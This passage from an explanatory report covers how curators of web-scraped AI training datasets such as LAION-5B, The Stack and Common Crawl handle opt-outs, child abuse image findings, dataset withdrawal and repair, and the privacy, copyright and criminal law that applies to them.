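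After Champandard complained publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the data and had found none. They may well have found none, because the law stops most people from searching for it properly. The warnings therefore remained anecdotal for about two years, and having more volunteers browse the dataset would not have helped.

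### How the search tools work and whom else they serve

LAION's search page returns the pictures that CLIP rates as most similar to typed words or an uploaded picture. Comparing a query with billions of pictures would take too long, so software of this kind sorts them into groups beforehand and searches only the groups closest to the query. It can therefore miss a picture that is in the dataset, so people who don't find themselves in the results can't be sure that the dataset has no pictures of them.

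People who search for pictures of themselves by name get poor results, because CLIP compares the name with what each picture shows, not with its caption. Uploading a photograph works better, but a stalker can just as easily upload a photograph of someone else. The similarity search that helped Thiel's team find abuse images could also help an offender find them. Curators can block some searches or require users to log in, but both measures make auditing harder.

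BigScience's search tool for its ROOTS text corpus can look for an exact phrase or rank passages by the words they share with a query. It covers parts of the corpus that the public cannot download. To limit the exposure of personal data, it shows only short passages and masks details such as email addresses. Users can flag a passage and explain what is wrong with it.

"Am I in The Stack" is simpler. A developer enters their username on GitHub, the site where BigCode collected the code, and gets a list of the matching repositories (project folders) in the dataset. Usernames are unique, so this is more reliable than searching for a face, but it doesn't find code that someone else has copied into another repository. BigCode also has a tool that checks whether a model's output matches its training data, which helps programmers who need to credit the original author.

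### The patient who found her medical photographs

In September 2022 Ars Technica reported that a Californian artist known as Lapine had uploaded a picture of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website for searching LAION-5B, and found two photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. She had agreed to their use only in her medical file. Her doctor had since died, and she did not know how the pictures had reached the web. A LAION engineer said the best remedy was to ask the website hosting the pictures to take them down, since LAION hosted no images.

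LAION gave Human Rights Watch similar advice two years later, when it urged the organisation to ask the children's families to take the pictures offline. The advice is reasonable because deleting an entry leaves the picture online for the next crawler to collect. But a patient also needs the entry deleted, because she may not be able to identify the website's owner or persuade him to remove the picture, and LAION can delete the entry in the meantime.

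LAION's FAQ now offers a removal form under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. People may use it if they appear in the picture or at its web address. LAION then investigates and, if it can verify the request, removes the entry from the copies it controls and from future releases, but it cannot remove the entry from old copies circulating as torrents. It does not count a name in a caption as personal data if the picture does not show the person and nothing else identifies them. That is a narrow reading, because the GDPR lists a name among the things that can identify someone.

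Copyright owners get less from LAION, which refuses their removal requests, arguing that European and German law let it use protected works for research. When a German stock photographer asked it to exclude his pictures in 2023, LAION billed him $979 for making an unjustified claim, according to 404 Media. Whether or not his claim was valid, the prospect of a bill would discourage others from complaining.

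### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode planned for removal from the start. It collected code only from repositories whose licences allow almost any use, then let the owners opt out, because many had chosen a licence before code-writing models existed.

In 2022, developers who wanted their code left out of BigCode's dataset had to fill in a form with their GitHub username and email address, wait for an invitation to a private repository and post a request there. A BigCode member checked each username by hand. The request covered all of the developer's public repositories, and BigCode promised to leave them out of the next release.

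*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a quicker version. The search tool links the developer to a ready-made request that takes two clicks to send, and software checks that the username matches. BigCode stores the request so that the code does not return in later versions of the dataset. According to BigCode, owners can now also choose particular repositories to remove, or ask it to remove their commits (recorded changes) and discussion posts.

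*SantaCoder* (2023), Hughes and colleagues, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) give the numbers for BigCode's three models.

| Model | Cut-off for requests | Who had opted out | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 138 repositories |
| StarCoder | February 2023 | 44 people | Their repositories (number not published) |
| StarCoder2 | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories with 22,066 files |

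The first nine people owned 299 repositories, but 161 of those repositories had no suitable licence and were never in the dataset. For every 30,000 files in StarCoder2's training set, about one file was removed before training.

So few requests could mean that most developers don't mind. Members of BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But the participants came mainly from research and open-data circles in North America and Europe, and people in those circles are probably more willing to share than most. Some who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without paying was unfair. Others worried about personal details in their files or about legal liability if a model reproduced their work.

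Only a repository's owner can opt out, which excludes many of the people who wrote the code. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project objects to the use of their work but has to ask someone with authority over the project's account to send the request.

A developer's code can also stay in The Stack after the developer opts out, through a copy in someone else's repository. Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded 137 million repositories containing 51.8 billion files, of which only 5.3 billion were unique, so each unique file appeared about ten times on average. BigCode kept a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence.

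### Versions that people have already downloaded

By May 2023, users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. BigCode's terms require users to replace their copies with the newest permitted version, and BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. It planned to update the dataset every three months. If BigCode could no longer maintain The Stack, it would stop distributing the dataset in its existing form and restrict its use further.

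This goes further than LAION's policy, but BigCode can't see whether a user has deleted an old copy. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer posting as arborelia complained that Hugging Face was itself still distributing version 2.0.1 after BigCode had removed the developer's code from version 2.1. The developer also complained that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the older version. Keeping old versions available helps researchers repeat experiments, but it defeats the purpose of the opt-out for anyone whose code is in them.

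Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from a trained model an open technical problem. An opt-out therefore has to arrive before training to be fully effective. BigCode announced the opt-out deadline for StarCoder2 on the social network X, where many of the affected developers would not have seen it.

This task is much larger for the latest version, The Stack v3. It draws on 224 million repositories, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, and its curators still remove code on request in later updates.

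### Refusing once for many datasets

Asking each curator separately is a lot of work for an artist whose pictures may be in dozens of datasets. Spawning, the company behind Have I Been Trained, set up a shared register instead. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, the artists who made *The Call*, were among the company's founders. People could search LAION-5B and mark pictures they did not want developers to use. Stability AI agreed in late 2022 to respect these choices when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.

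By March 2023 the register covered about 80 million images. Most came through agreements with large art and stock-photo platforms, not from individuals searching for their own work. Registering a picture did not delete it from LAION-5B, so it was protected only from developers who chose to check the register. Registration also had no effect on models already trained, much as publishers' requests to Common Crawl leave its old snapshots unchanged.

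All of these procedures require people to know or suspect that they are in a dataset. If only 1% of the people affected have heard of the dataset, even a perfect opt-out form will protect at most that 1%. The children in Human Rights Watch's reports were in no position to search for their own pictures, and their parents had little reason to. One Australian picture gives the names, ages (three and four) and preschool of two boys who appear nowhere else online.

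Curators could ask permission first, as some people who opted out of The Stack wanted, but they cannot contact billions of strangers, so they would have to collect far less. When curators don't ask first, requests made on behalf of many people have had the widest reach. Human Rights Watch found pictures of children who would never have complained, and platforms registered millions of pictures for opt-out at once. However, an intermediary may refuse on behalf of an artist who would have been happy to take part.

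### The dispute over Stanford's disclosure

LAION says it learned of the Stanford findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It withdrew the dataset that day. Computer security researchers usually tell the maker of faulty software first and give it time to fix the fault, often 90 days. LAION argues that Stanford should have done the same, because people could keep downloading the links in the meantime.

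Thiel, who had worked in computer security for about ten years, told 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the release. He said the team did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". He did not explain why he had not contacted LAION, either there or in his interview with Hendrix.

He could have given some reasons. A software maker can send its users a repaired version, but LAION could not repair the copies of LAION-5B that people already had, and those people needed to hear about the problem. LAION and Hugging Face had also taken seven months to handle an earlier report. According to Stanford University, the team did tell NCMEC and the Canadian hotline C3P, which could get the pictures taken offline.

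None of this required keeping LAION uninformed until the last day. Once C3P had confirmed the first matches, the Stanford team could have warned LAION privately and given it a week to withdraw the dataset, without delaying the report. LAION has a fair complaint about those final weeks. But it had known since 2021 that its data might contain such links, and it could have asked a hotline for help at any time before Stanford did.

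### What a working complaints channel needs

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants every dataset to have a reporting route, but the 2022 report to Hugging Face suggests that this is not enough. Someone also has to be responsible for reading the reports and answering them within a fixed time, even after the original project has ended.

Reports of possible CSAM need their own procedure. The person reporting should send only the entry's number or web address, never the picture. The curators can then hide the entry immediately and pass the address to a hotline without opening it. Since a large dataset loses little when curators delete a harmless picture, they can be generous with privacy requests, as LAION was when it removed links reported by Human Rights Watch that it could not confirm as private. If curators demanded proof that a photograph came from a patient's medical file, she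 would have to disclose more about herself to have it removed.

When someone reports an entry, curators should also look for copies of it, because deleting only that entry may leave the same picture elsewhere in the table. *Into the LAIONs Den* cites research finding that nearly 30% of the entries in the English part of LAION-5B, about 700 million, are duplicates. Curators can use hashes to find many of these copies and a stored list of removals, like BigCode's, to keep them out of the next release.

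Finally, researchers need a contact for serious findings and a deadline by which the curators promise to respond. If the curators miss it, the researchers can justifiably publish. Curators could also publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to answer and how many entries they remove, without naming complainants. Outsiders could then spot a seven-month delay while it was still happening.

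## Withdrawing and repairing a published dataset

Curators can handle most complaints by deleting entries from the next release. But after outside experts confirmed about 1,000 links to CSAM in LAION-5B, LAION had to take the whole dataset offline, identify the illegal entries without viewing the images, and publish a corrected version without revealing where to find them.

### Taking LAION-5B offline

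On 19 December 2023 LAION took down LAION-5B, the older LAION-400M and every derivative dataset it could reach. It called the withdrawal temporary and precautionary, but in the same statement it mentioned a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and wrote that Article 17 of the GDPR required abuse data to be deleted immediately. LAION also deleted data from any storage it could access where it suspected links to abuse material, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

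People who wanted to clean their copies had few ways to identify the illegal material. LAION could not give them a list of the illegal links, and most had no access to a hotline's hashes. Their legal position was also unclear. David Thiel, who had found the images, told Hendrix that the law is usually aimed at more deliberate conduct than holding a thousand illegal files among almost six billion. He thought nobody was quite sure how it applied to research groups with copies.

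### Publishing a repair without publishing the links

Thiel had begun his project hoping to find the images, get them out of the dataset and be done. Then he considered how curators store these datasets. They use Git, a system that records every change, so deleting a few thousand links would produce a public log listing exactly those links. Removing the log would not help, because anyone who had kept the old table could compare it with the new one:

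deleted entries = old table − new table

A precise repair would therefore have given offenders a directory of abuse images, some of them still online.

LAION's solution was to delete far more than the illegal entries. It removed the 2,236 links that matched hashes of known or suspected abuse images. It also removed entries that its classifier had scored above 0.95 for explicit content, if their text contained suspicious keywords. Child protection organisations had recommended the keywords. LAION puts the total at about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, so the share that matched a hash is

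2,236 ÷ 65,000,000 ≈ 1 in 29,000

The extra deletions make the illegal links harder to find but do not hide them completely, because the matches are still about 90 times as common among the deleted entries as in LAION-5B as a whole. Deleting the 65 million entries may also have removed links to abuse images that no hotline has catalogued.

A laboratory that has already downloaded the pictures can use the same comparison to clean its copy. It deletes every picture whose entry is missing from the new table, without learning which ones were illegal and without downloading billions of pictures again.

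LAION released the repaired dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions. The "research" version omits the 65 million entries, while the "research-safe" version omits everything with an explicit-content score above 0.45, about 176 million entries in all. The research version therefore keeps about 111 million probably explicit entries alongside ordinary pictures of children, a combination that Thorn advises developers to avoid. Thiel had said in 2023 that continued use of these datasets would require "something a bit more drastic" than trimming links, such as removing explicit material or all images of children. Only the research-safe version partly does this.

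The deletions LAION describes don't fully explain the difference between its published totals. Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 entries, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. The described deletions account for 65 million of the missing entries, or 176 million if the new total refers to the safer version. LAION does not explain the rest. One guess is that it dropped entries for which it had no image hash. A laboratory that cleans its copy by comparing the old and new tables could delete far more images than LAION's description suggests, without knowing why.

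### What each hash list contributed

In March 2023, LAION computed exact hashes of the images in LAION-5B as a precaution, following a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues of how attackers might plant false pictures in a dataset. A year later, it compared those hashes with the hotlines' lists, so it could match the images without opening any links. Without the hashes, it would have had to download the surviving pictures again, including the illegal ones.

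The hashes came from two hotlines, the IWF in Britain and C3P in Canada, and from Thiel.

| Source | Matching date in 2024 | Hashes supplied | Matching links | Share of all 2,236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | 22 February and 26 March | 2.2 million | 18 | 1% |
| C3P | 20 March | 14 million | 1,129 | 50% |
| Thiel | 24 April | 3,114 | 1,714 | 77% |

C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced 63 times as many matches, so the length of a list is a poor guide to its usefulness for a particular dataset. The IWF was the hotline LAION already worked with at the time of the takedown. If LAION had used only the IWF's list, it would have found less than 1% of the links it eventually removed.

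The table lists 2,861 matches but only 2,236 different links, because some links matched more than one list. The IWF's list can account for at most 18 of the 625 extra matches, so between 607 and 625 links must have matched both C3P's list and Thiel's. C3P's 14 million hashes therefore matched only about 36% of the links that Thiel's much shorter list matched.

For two months, LAION had no hashes to match. The matching then took about two months, from late February to late April, and LAION released the repaired dataset four months later. A curator who arranges access to hotline lists before publishing a dataset could shorten the first delay considerably.

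### Whether 2,236 is an upper limit

LAION's limit of 2,236 links covers only unaltered copies of catalogued pictures. It also depends on hashes that LAION computed months after releasing the dataset. If a link had died by then, LAION would have needed a saved copy of the picture to hash it.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many known images they missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain *a* and *b* fish, and *m* fish are in both, then the total is about

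*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

With C3P's 1,129 links, Thiel's 1,714 and an overlap of about 616, the estimate is

1,129 × 1,714 / 616 ≈ 3,100

or about 900 links that neither list identified.

This method assumes that a link on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, which is doubtful here. Widely shared pictures are more likely to be on both lists, and this would make the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if Thiel and C3P had tended to find different kinds of pictures. It also excludes photographs that no investigator or hotline had ever seen.

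At least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION does not say why. The unmatched hashes probably came from pictures that his team had found through LAION-5B, in which case some of the files may have changed between LAION's hashing in early 2023 and his search that autumn. LAION's matching therefore cannot set a maximum for the whole dataset, though LAION may well be right that the number of known images was in the low thousands.

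### Removal requests to Common Crawl

LAION replaced one table of links with another. Common Crawl, whose web archive supplied those links, says it can't alter its published files, but some publishers say it led them to believe it could.

*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, began requesting removals in July 2024. Piracy Monitor's *AI data-set supplier Common Crawl agrees to stop illegal copying* lists a September press release in which the alliance announced that the copying had stopped. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

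Journalist Alex Reisner, writing for *The Atlantic*, checked these assurances against the archive. According to PPC Land's summary of his November 2025 investigation, he found many articles from the *Times* and the alliance's members still there. He found no sign in the storage system's records that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. Common Crawl's search page also returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. Reisner found the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains in several crawls. At least one publisher had concluded from the search page that its articles were gone.

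Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied that the organization had lied to publishers. In his reply, he wrote that nobody there had ever claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete", and that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works, not what the archive contains.

This explains the search results but not the percentages. If nobody can delete anything from the files, half of a publisher's articles cannot have been removed. The lawyer may have been counting pages hidden from the index, but the message to the alliance referred to removal "from the data archive". Skrenta did not answer Reisner's question about where the figures came from. The evidence shows that publishers received misleading information, but not whether anyone intended to mislead them.

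Digital Content Next, a trade body, describes another explanation in a cease-and-desist letter it sent to Common Crawl in June 2026. In the letter, quoted by Tobitt, the trade body says that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost of overcoming technical problems prevented it. An archive could still write new files without the refused pages and rebuild its index, though this would be expensive for petabytes of data and would stop researchers from repeating work on the original files. The trade body's lawyers are considering whether Common Crawl's statements amount to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

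Another trade body, News/Media Alliance, had written in April. *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* lists its demands, including that Common Crawl delete articles from its archive on request and ban AI uses in its terms. Common Crawl could meet the second demand without changing any archive files. But in its response to a British government consultation, it argued that whoever trains on the data, not the organisation that archives it, should apply opt-outs.

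Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announces another 2.2 billion pages, collected between 6 and 19 November. Since the spring, Common Crawl has also put parts of the archive on Hugging Face as an experiment, so a full deletion would now have to cover that site too.

No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl, but *The New York Times* and three other newspapers have sued Brave, a company they accuse of selling scraped articles to AI firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). Developers have made more than 50 training datasets from Common Crawl's archive, and users have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times. Deleting articles from the archive would not remove them from those datasets.

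### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in The Pile, had spread in the same way. In August 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance got the website hosting it to take it down, but the makers of RedPajama, another open text dataset, had already copied it into theirs.

The legal disputes have continued for years after the takedown. In February 2026, Adobe faced another proposed class action, which accuses it of training its SlimLM models on copyrighted books in the RedPajama and Common Crawl datasets (Atkins, 2026, *Adobe Faces Another Suit Over Alleged AI Training Piracy*).

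Researchers have continued to use datasets after their makers withdrew them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study by Peng and colleagues, which found that published papers had used three such datasets hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal. The three were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces; DukeMTMC, surveillance video from the Duke University campus; and Tiny Images, about 80 million small pictures from the web.

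*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes how Sasha Luccioni, Frances Corry and colleagues traced six popular datasets that people kept using after their withdrawal. This happened partly because the curators had often failed to announce the withdrawal clearly enough to discourage use. The guide calls these "zombie datasets" and warns that they can also persist inside other datasets.

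*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that, when curators withdraw a dataset, hosting sites require a standard report stating the reasons and what should happen next. The site would keep that report on a permanent page with the dataset's original description. The dataset's DOI, the permanent identifier that papers cite, should link to this page so that a reader who follows an old citation finds the warning instead of a dead link. This would help researchers who don't know about a withdrawal, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from knowingly continuing to use the dataset.

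*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) notes that training datasets are harder to retire than benchmarks, the test sets that researchers use to compare models. Researchers can run a replacement test on the same models immediately, but developers must retrain a model to benefit from a replacement training dataset, so keeping the old model is much cheaper.

Some developers have moved to the repaired LAION data. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) presents a dataset based on Re-LAION-5B. But nobody knows how many developers still use the old version. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that developers still widely use LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of pictures that software selected as attractive, and that they have become more cautious about disclosing their training data.

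### Models trained on the withdrawn data

When Thiel spoke to Hendrix ten days after the takedown, he knew of no model that anyone had withdrawn because of his findings. He thought it was more important to withdraw the models than the dataset, because most of the harm came from the models. There were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and users had trained many of them further to produce explicit pictures. His report recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing the ones that lacked safety measures.

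Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its repaired dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed the model, calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. His question may have prompted the removal, but Runway did not say so. Thiel praised LAION's repair and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

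Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 too late to have much effect on offenders. Three months later, a Partnership on AI case study on Thorn's work (2024) reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark web communities. Offenders had trained some of these models further on real abuse images.

Copies of a model can spread quickly because people convert it into formats that suit different software. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measured this for language models stripped of their safety training. Other people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 repackaged copies, more than nine each. Deleting the original leaves those copies in place, often on other people's accounts or other sites. The study did not cover image generators, but people can copy those just as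 freely.

A model retrained on Re-LAION-5B would not have learned from the abuse images LAION identified, but it might not be much safer. Thiel's report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024), concludes that the abuse images probably influenced the models' output, but not necessarily much beyond what the models could produce by combining sexual activity with children. The report also raises a concern about repeated copies of the same picture, which can reinforce a model's memory of a particular victim. Retraining could matter a great deal to that victim even if the model's general abilities hardly changed.

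### A withdrawal procedure

Curators who receive a credible report of serious harm should first stop downloads of the dataset and its derivatives from every site they control. LAION did this within a day of hearing about Stanford's findings. If the dataset contains only links, the curators should ask a hotline and a lawyer whether they may keep one locked copy of the table, because they will need its entries and hashes for the repair. If they hold the image files, they need legal advice before moving or deleting any suspected CSAM, since police or a hotline may want it as evidence.

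The same day, they should notify the platforms that host copies and everyone known to have one. LAION had to rely on a public appeal, whereas *BabelFake* (2026) plans to record every approved recipient of its multilingual deepfake dataset. If a participant withdraws, it will tell recipients which items to delete, and the data-use agreement will oblige them to comply. The paper acknowledges that copies already distributed can't be recalled. Re-LAION-5B requires users to state their affiliation, which should make them easier to reach next time.

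After withdrawing the dataset, curators should repair it using hashes from more than one hotline, because the hotlines' lists overlapped little for LAION-5B. Where curators hold the images or can lawfully have a service fetch them, perceptual hashes will also find altered copies. The new release needs its own version number and a count of deletions for each reason. Such a count would have explained the missing entries in Re-LAION-5B. Versions are easy to confuse without clear labels. Researchers used the Iris dataset, a small table of flower measurements, for years before someone noticed that several versions with different values were circulating.

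Curators can then publish a difference file so that people with old copies can clean them. For a copyright complaint, a plain list of deleted entries may be enough. For CSAM or private photographs of children, the file must also include many other deletions, as LAION's did, so that users can't tell which entries are the sensitive ones. A hotline should check before release that nothing in the file identifies them. A dataset with only a few thousand entries is too small for this method, so its curators should withdraw the old version completely and ask users to delete every copy.

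The last step is to trace derivative datasets and send their curators the difference file. Searching by name misses many of them. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) describes a GitHub search for the names of withdrawn datasets that found no machine learning systems using them, but it cites an earlier study that found 21 projects still using MS-Celeb-1M. Comparing hashes or web addresses works better when curators have renamed or mixed the data. It can also find the same images in datasets that are not derivatives. Hong and colleagues point out, for example, that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from Common Crawl. CommonPool's curators published exact hashes of its images, so a hotline could check them without downloading the images if its list used the same type of hash.

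Tracing would be easier if every derivative had to name its source. In 2024, Stefan Baack, a former Mozilla researcher, suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit it, which would help publishers find out where their articles had been used. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the proposal but would not adopt it. "We can't police that whole thing," he said. "It's not our job."

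## Who is responsible: curators, platforms, model developers and funders

Almost anyone involved with a web-scraped dataset could say, as Skrenta did, that policing its users is not their job. Common Crawl leaves opt-outs to whoever trains on its archive. LAION refers people to the websites that host their pictures, and model developers can say that they only downloaded what others had published. The law assigns some of these responsibilities, but divides them differently for privacy, copyright and abuse images.

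### Data protection law

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Hong and colleagues compared the GDPR with two American state laws to see whom each law would apply to in the case of CommonPool.

| Law | Whom it covers | Minimum size | Data already public on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone in the EU who processes personal data, and outsiders who offer services to people there or monitor them | None | Covered |
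| California Consumer Privacy Act | For-profit businesses operating in California | For example, $25 million in revenue | Partly exempt |
| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | Businesses and, since 2025, nonprofits that operate in Oregon or target its residents | Data on 100,000 residents | Largely exempt |

If the wedding guest finds her picture in a dataset that LAION compiled, she can use the GDPR, because LAION is based in Germany. If American academics compiled the dataset and she lives in California, the state's act gives her no claim against them, since they are not a business. She may have a claim against a large company that trained on the dataset, unless her picture counts as "publicly available". That depends on who made the picture public and how, so a leaked photograph would not count.

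Oregon's threshold sounds high, but a web-scale dataset easily passes it. CommonPool's face detector found a face in about a quarter of the pictures that Hong and colleagues sampled. If Oregonians appear in proportion to their share of the world's population (about 0.05%), the number of pictures showing one is roughly

12.8 billion × 0.25 × 0.0005 = 1.6 million

Some people appear many times, but the number of different Oregonians still likely exceeds 100,000. Hong and colleagues argue that anyone covered by the Oregon act needs consent to use children's data, even if it came from a public website. A company could answer that the act does not count publicly available information as personal data.

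The GDPR requires much more. A controller needs a legal basis for using the data. Without consent, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which the controller must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Using health details and other sensitive data requires a further justification. Scientific research can provide one if there are safeguards, but a company training a product probably can't rely on it. The controller must also collect no more data than it needs. Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone could explain why a general image model needs 136,000 people's résumés.

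Controllers must normally tell people that they hold their data. If that would take disproportionate effort, they can publish a notice instead, as LAION did. They must also answer requests for access and deletion. Finding one person among billions of pictures is very hard, but Hong and colleagues don't expect regulators to accept this difficulty as an excuse.

It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to curators outside Europe. European regulators applied it to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs for face recognition, because they judged that it was monitoring people in the EU. Hong and colleagues think that crawling European websites could also count as monitoring. The case for applying the GDPR to a research dataset seems weaker, because its curators are not trying to identify or track anyone.

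Hong and colleagues prefer to fix problems at the curator (the "root") rather than in every model trained on the data (the "leaves"). California's law, by contrast, mostly leaves academic and nonprofit curators alone and regulates the companies that use their work.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, the stock photographer whom LAION billed after he asked it to exclude his pictures, sued LAION in Hamburg. He had offered a photograph through an agency whose website banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded the agency's preview image and compared it with the caption. LAION then added the picture's web address to its dataset.

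Kneschke lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, summarises the appeal ruling. The judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that German law's two exceptions for text and data mining (automated analysis of works to extract information) both applied.

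The first exception covers research organisations with non-commercial aims, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. The judges counted LAION as such an organisation. Companies could also use the dataset, but that didn't disqualify LAION because it offered the dataset to everyone.

The second exception is open to anyone, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the rights in machine-readable form. The agency had written its ban in ordinary prose and had not mentioned text and data mining by name. According to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the judges held that software must be able to interpret a reservation, and that the software of 2021 could not have interpreted this one. This reasoning may not help anyone who scrapes the same page now, since a language model can easily determine whether a website's terms forbid scraping.

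Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not any later training, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because mining means analysing large amounts of data and the software had compared one picture with one caption. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. LAION's argument seems stronger, since its software made the same comparison billions of times.

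The German exceptions implement an EU directive, so the court may have to refer open questions to the EU's Court of Justice before ruling. A week after the hearing, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the German court was "poised" to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) dates the German decision to 17 December 2026. That decision could therefore be a referral instead of a final ruling.

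In a related case before the EU court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, wrote that the general mining exception usually covers AI training, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports. Developers would still need lawful access to the works, which rules out obvious pirate sites. His opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. He also considered the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, so the court may not answer them.

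Even a final victory for LAION would protect only LAION's own copies. A company that develops a model from LAION's table of links has to download every picture again, which creates new copies. It usually can't claim to be a research organisation, so in Germany it would have to rely on the general exception, which doesn't cover works whose rightsholders have opted out. The company therefore faces a harder legal question than LAION does. It also can't easily check the terms that applied to each picture, because LAION's table omits the address of the page where the picture appeared.

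German law denies the research exception to an organisation if a company has both decisive influence over the organisation and preferential access to its results. A sponsor such as Stability AI could therefore endanger a curator's legal position by asking for early or exclusive access. Releasing the dataset to everyone at the same time makes preferential access harder to prove.

### Abuse images that nobody has looked at

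American law punishes people who knowingly possess child sexual abuse material. In Britain, the Criminal Justice Act 1988 gives a defence to someone who had not seen an image and neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A laboratory that downloaded LAION-5B in 2022 could probably have used that defence. It would be much harder to use after December 2023, when Stanford's findings gave everyone with a copy cause to suspect that the dataset contained such material.

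According to Kale and colleagues, US law obliges both AI developers and the platforms that host AI tools to report abuse material and keep records of it. The duty to report begins when a company learns of the material. Federal law does not require companies to search for it, so a company that never checks its training data may have nothing to report. This gives companies a reason not to check, although those that do get free hash lists and a clear route to a hotline.

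Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, points out that American law defines child sexual abuse material as a visual depiction, which a model's weights (the numbers it learned) probably are not. If so, a developer could delete the illegal pictures and lawfully keep the model trained on them. Gupta wants Congress to outlaw models trained mainly to produce abuse images. That ban would not cover a general image generator whose training data included a few such images.

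Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to possess a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. It also lets a minister permit chosen organisations to possess such tools for testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) announced this testing defence as a late addition to the bill. The government told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" when they tested models (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

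This is close to what Kale and colleagues had asked lawmakers for, but it depends on whom the minister authorises. It also concerns what a technology can generate, so a volunteer who wants to open a suspicious picture in a training dataset has no obvious protection under it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main training-data duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires them to have a policy for respecting machine-readable copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of open-source models must also do both.

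Publishing a dataset does not trigger these duties, because a dataset is neither an AI model nor an AI system. The Act's preamble only encourages people who release open-source components to document them, for example with datasheets. If LAION released a general-purpose model, it would have to publish a summary of its training data, but it does not have to publish one for LAION-5B.

The summaries could still help data subjects. If a developer's summary lists LAION-5B, the wedding guest can learn that the developer may have used her picture, though the summary need not list individual works. The law firm Freshfields expects the Hamburg ruling to matter worldwide because of the Act's compliance obligations. A developer outside Europe that wants to sell a model there also needs a policy on opt-outs and must decide whether a ban written in prose counts as one.

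### "Only links"

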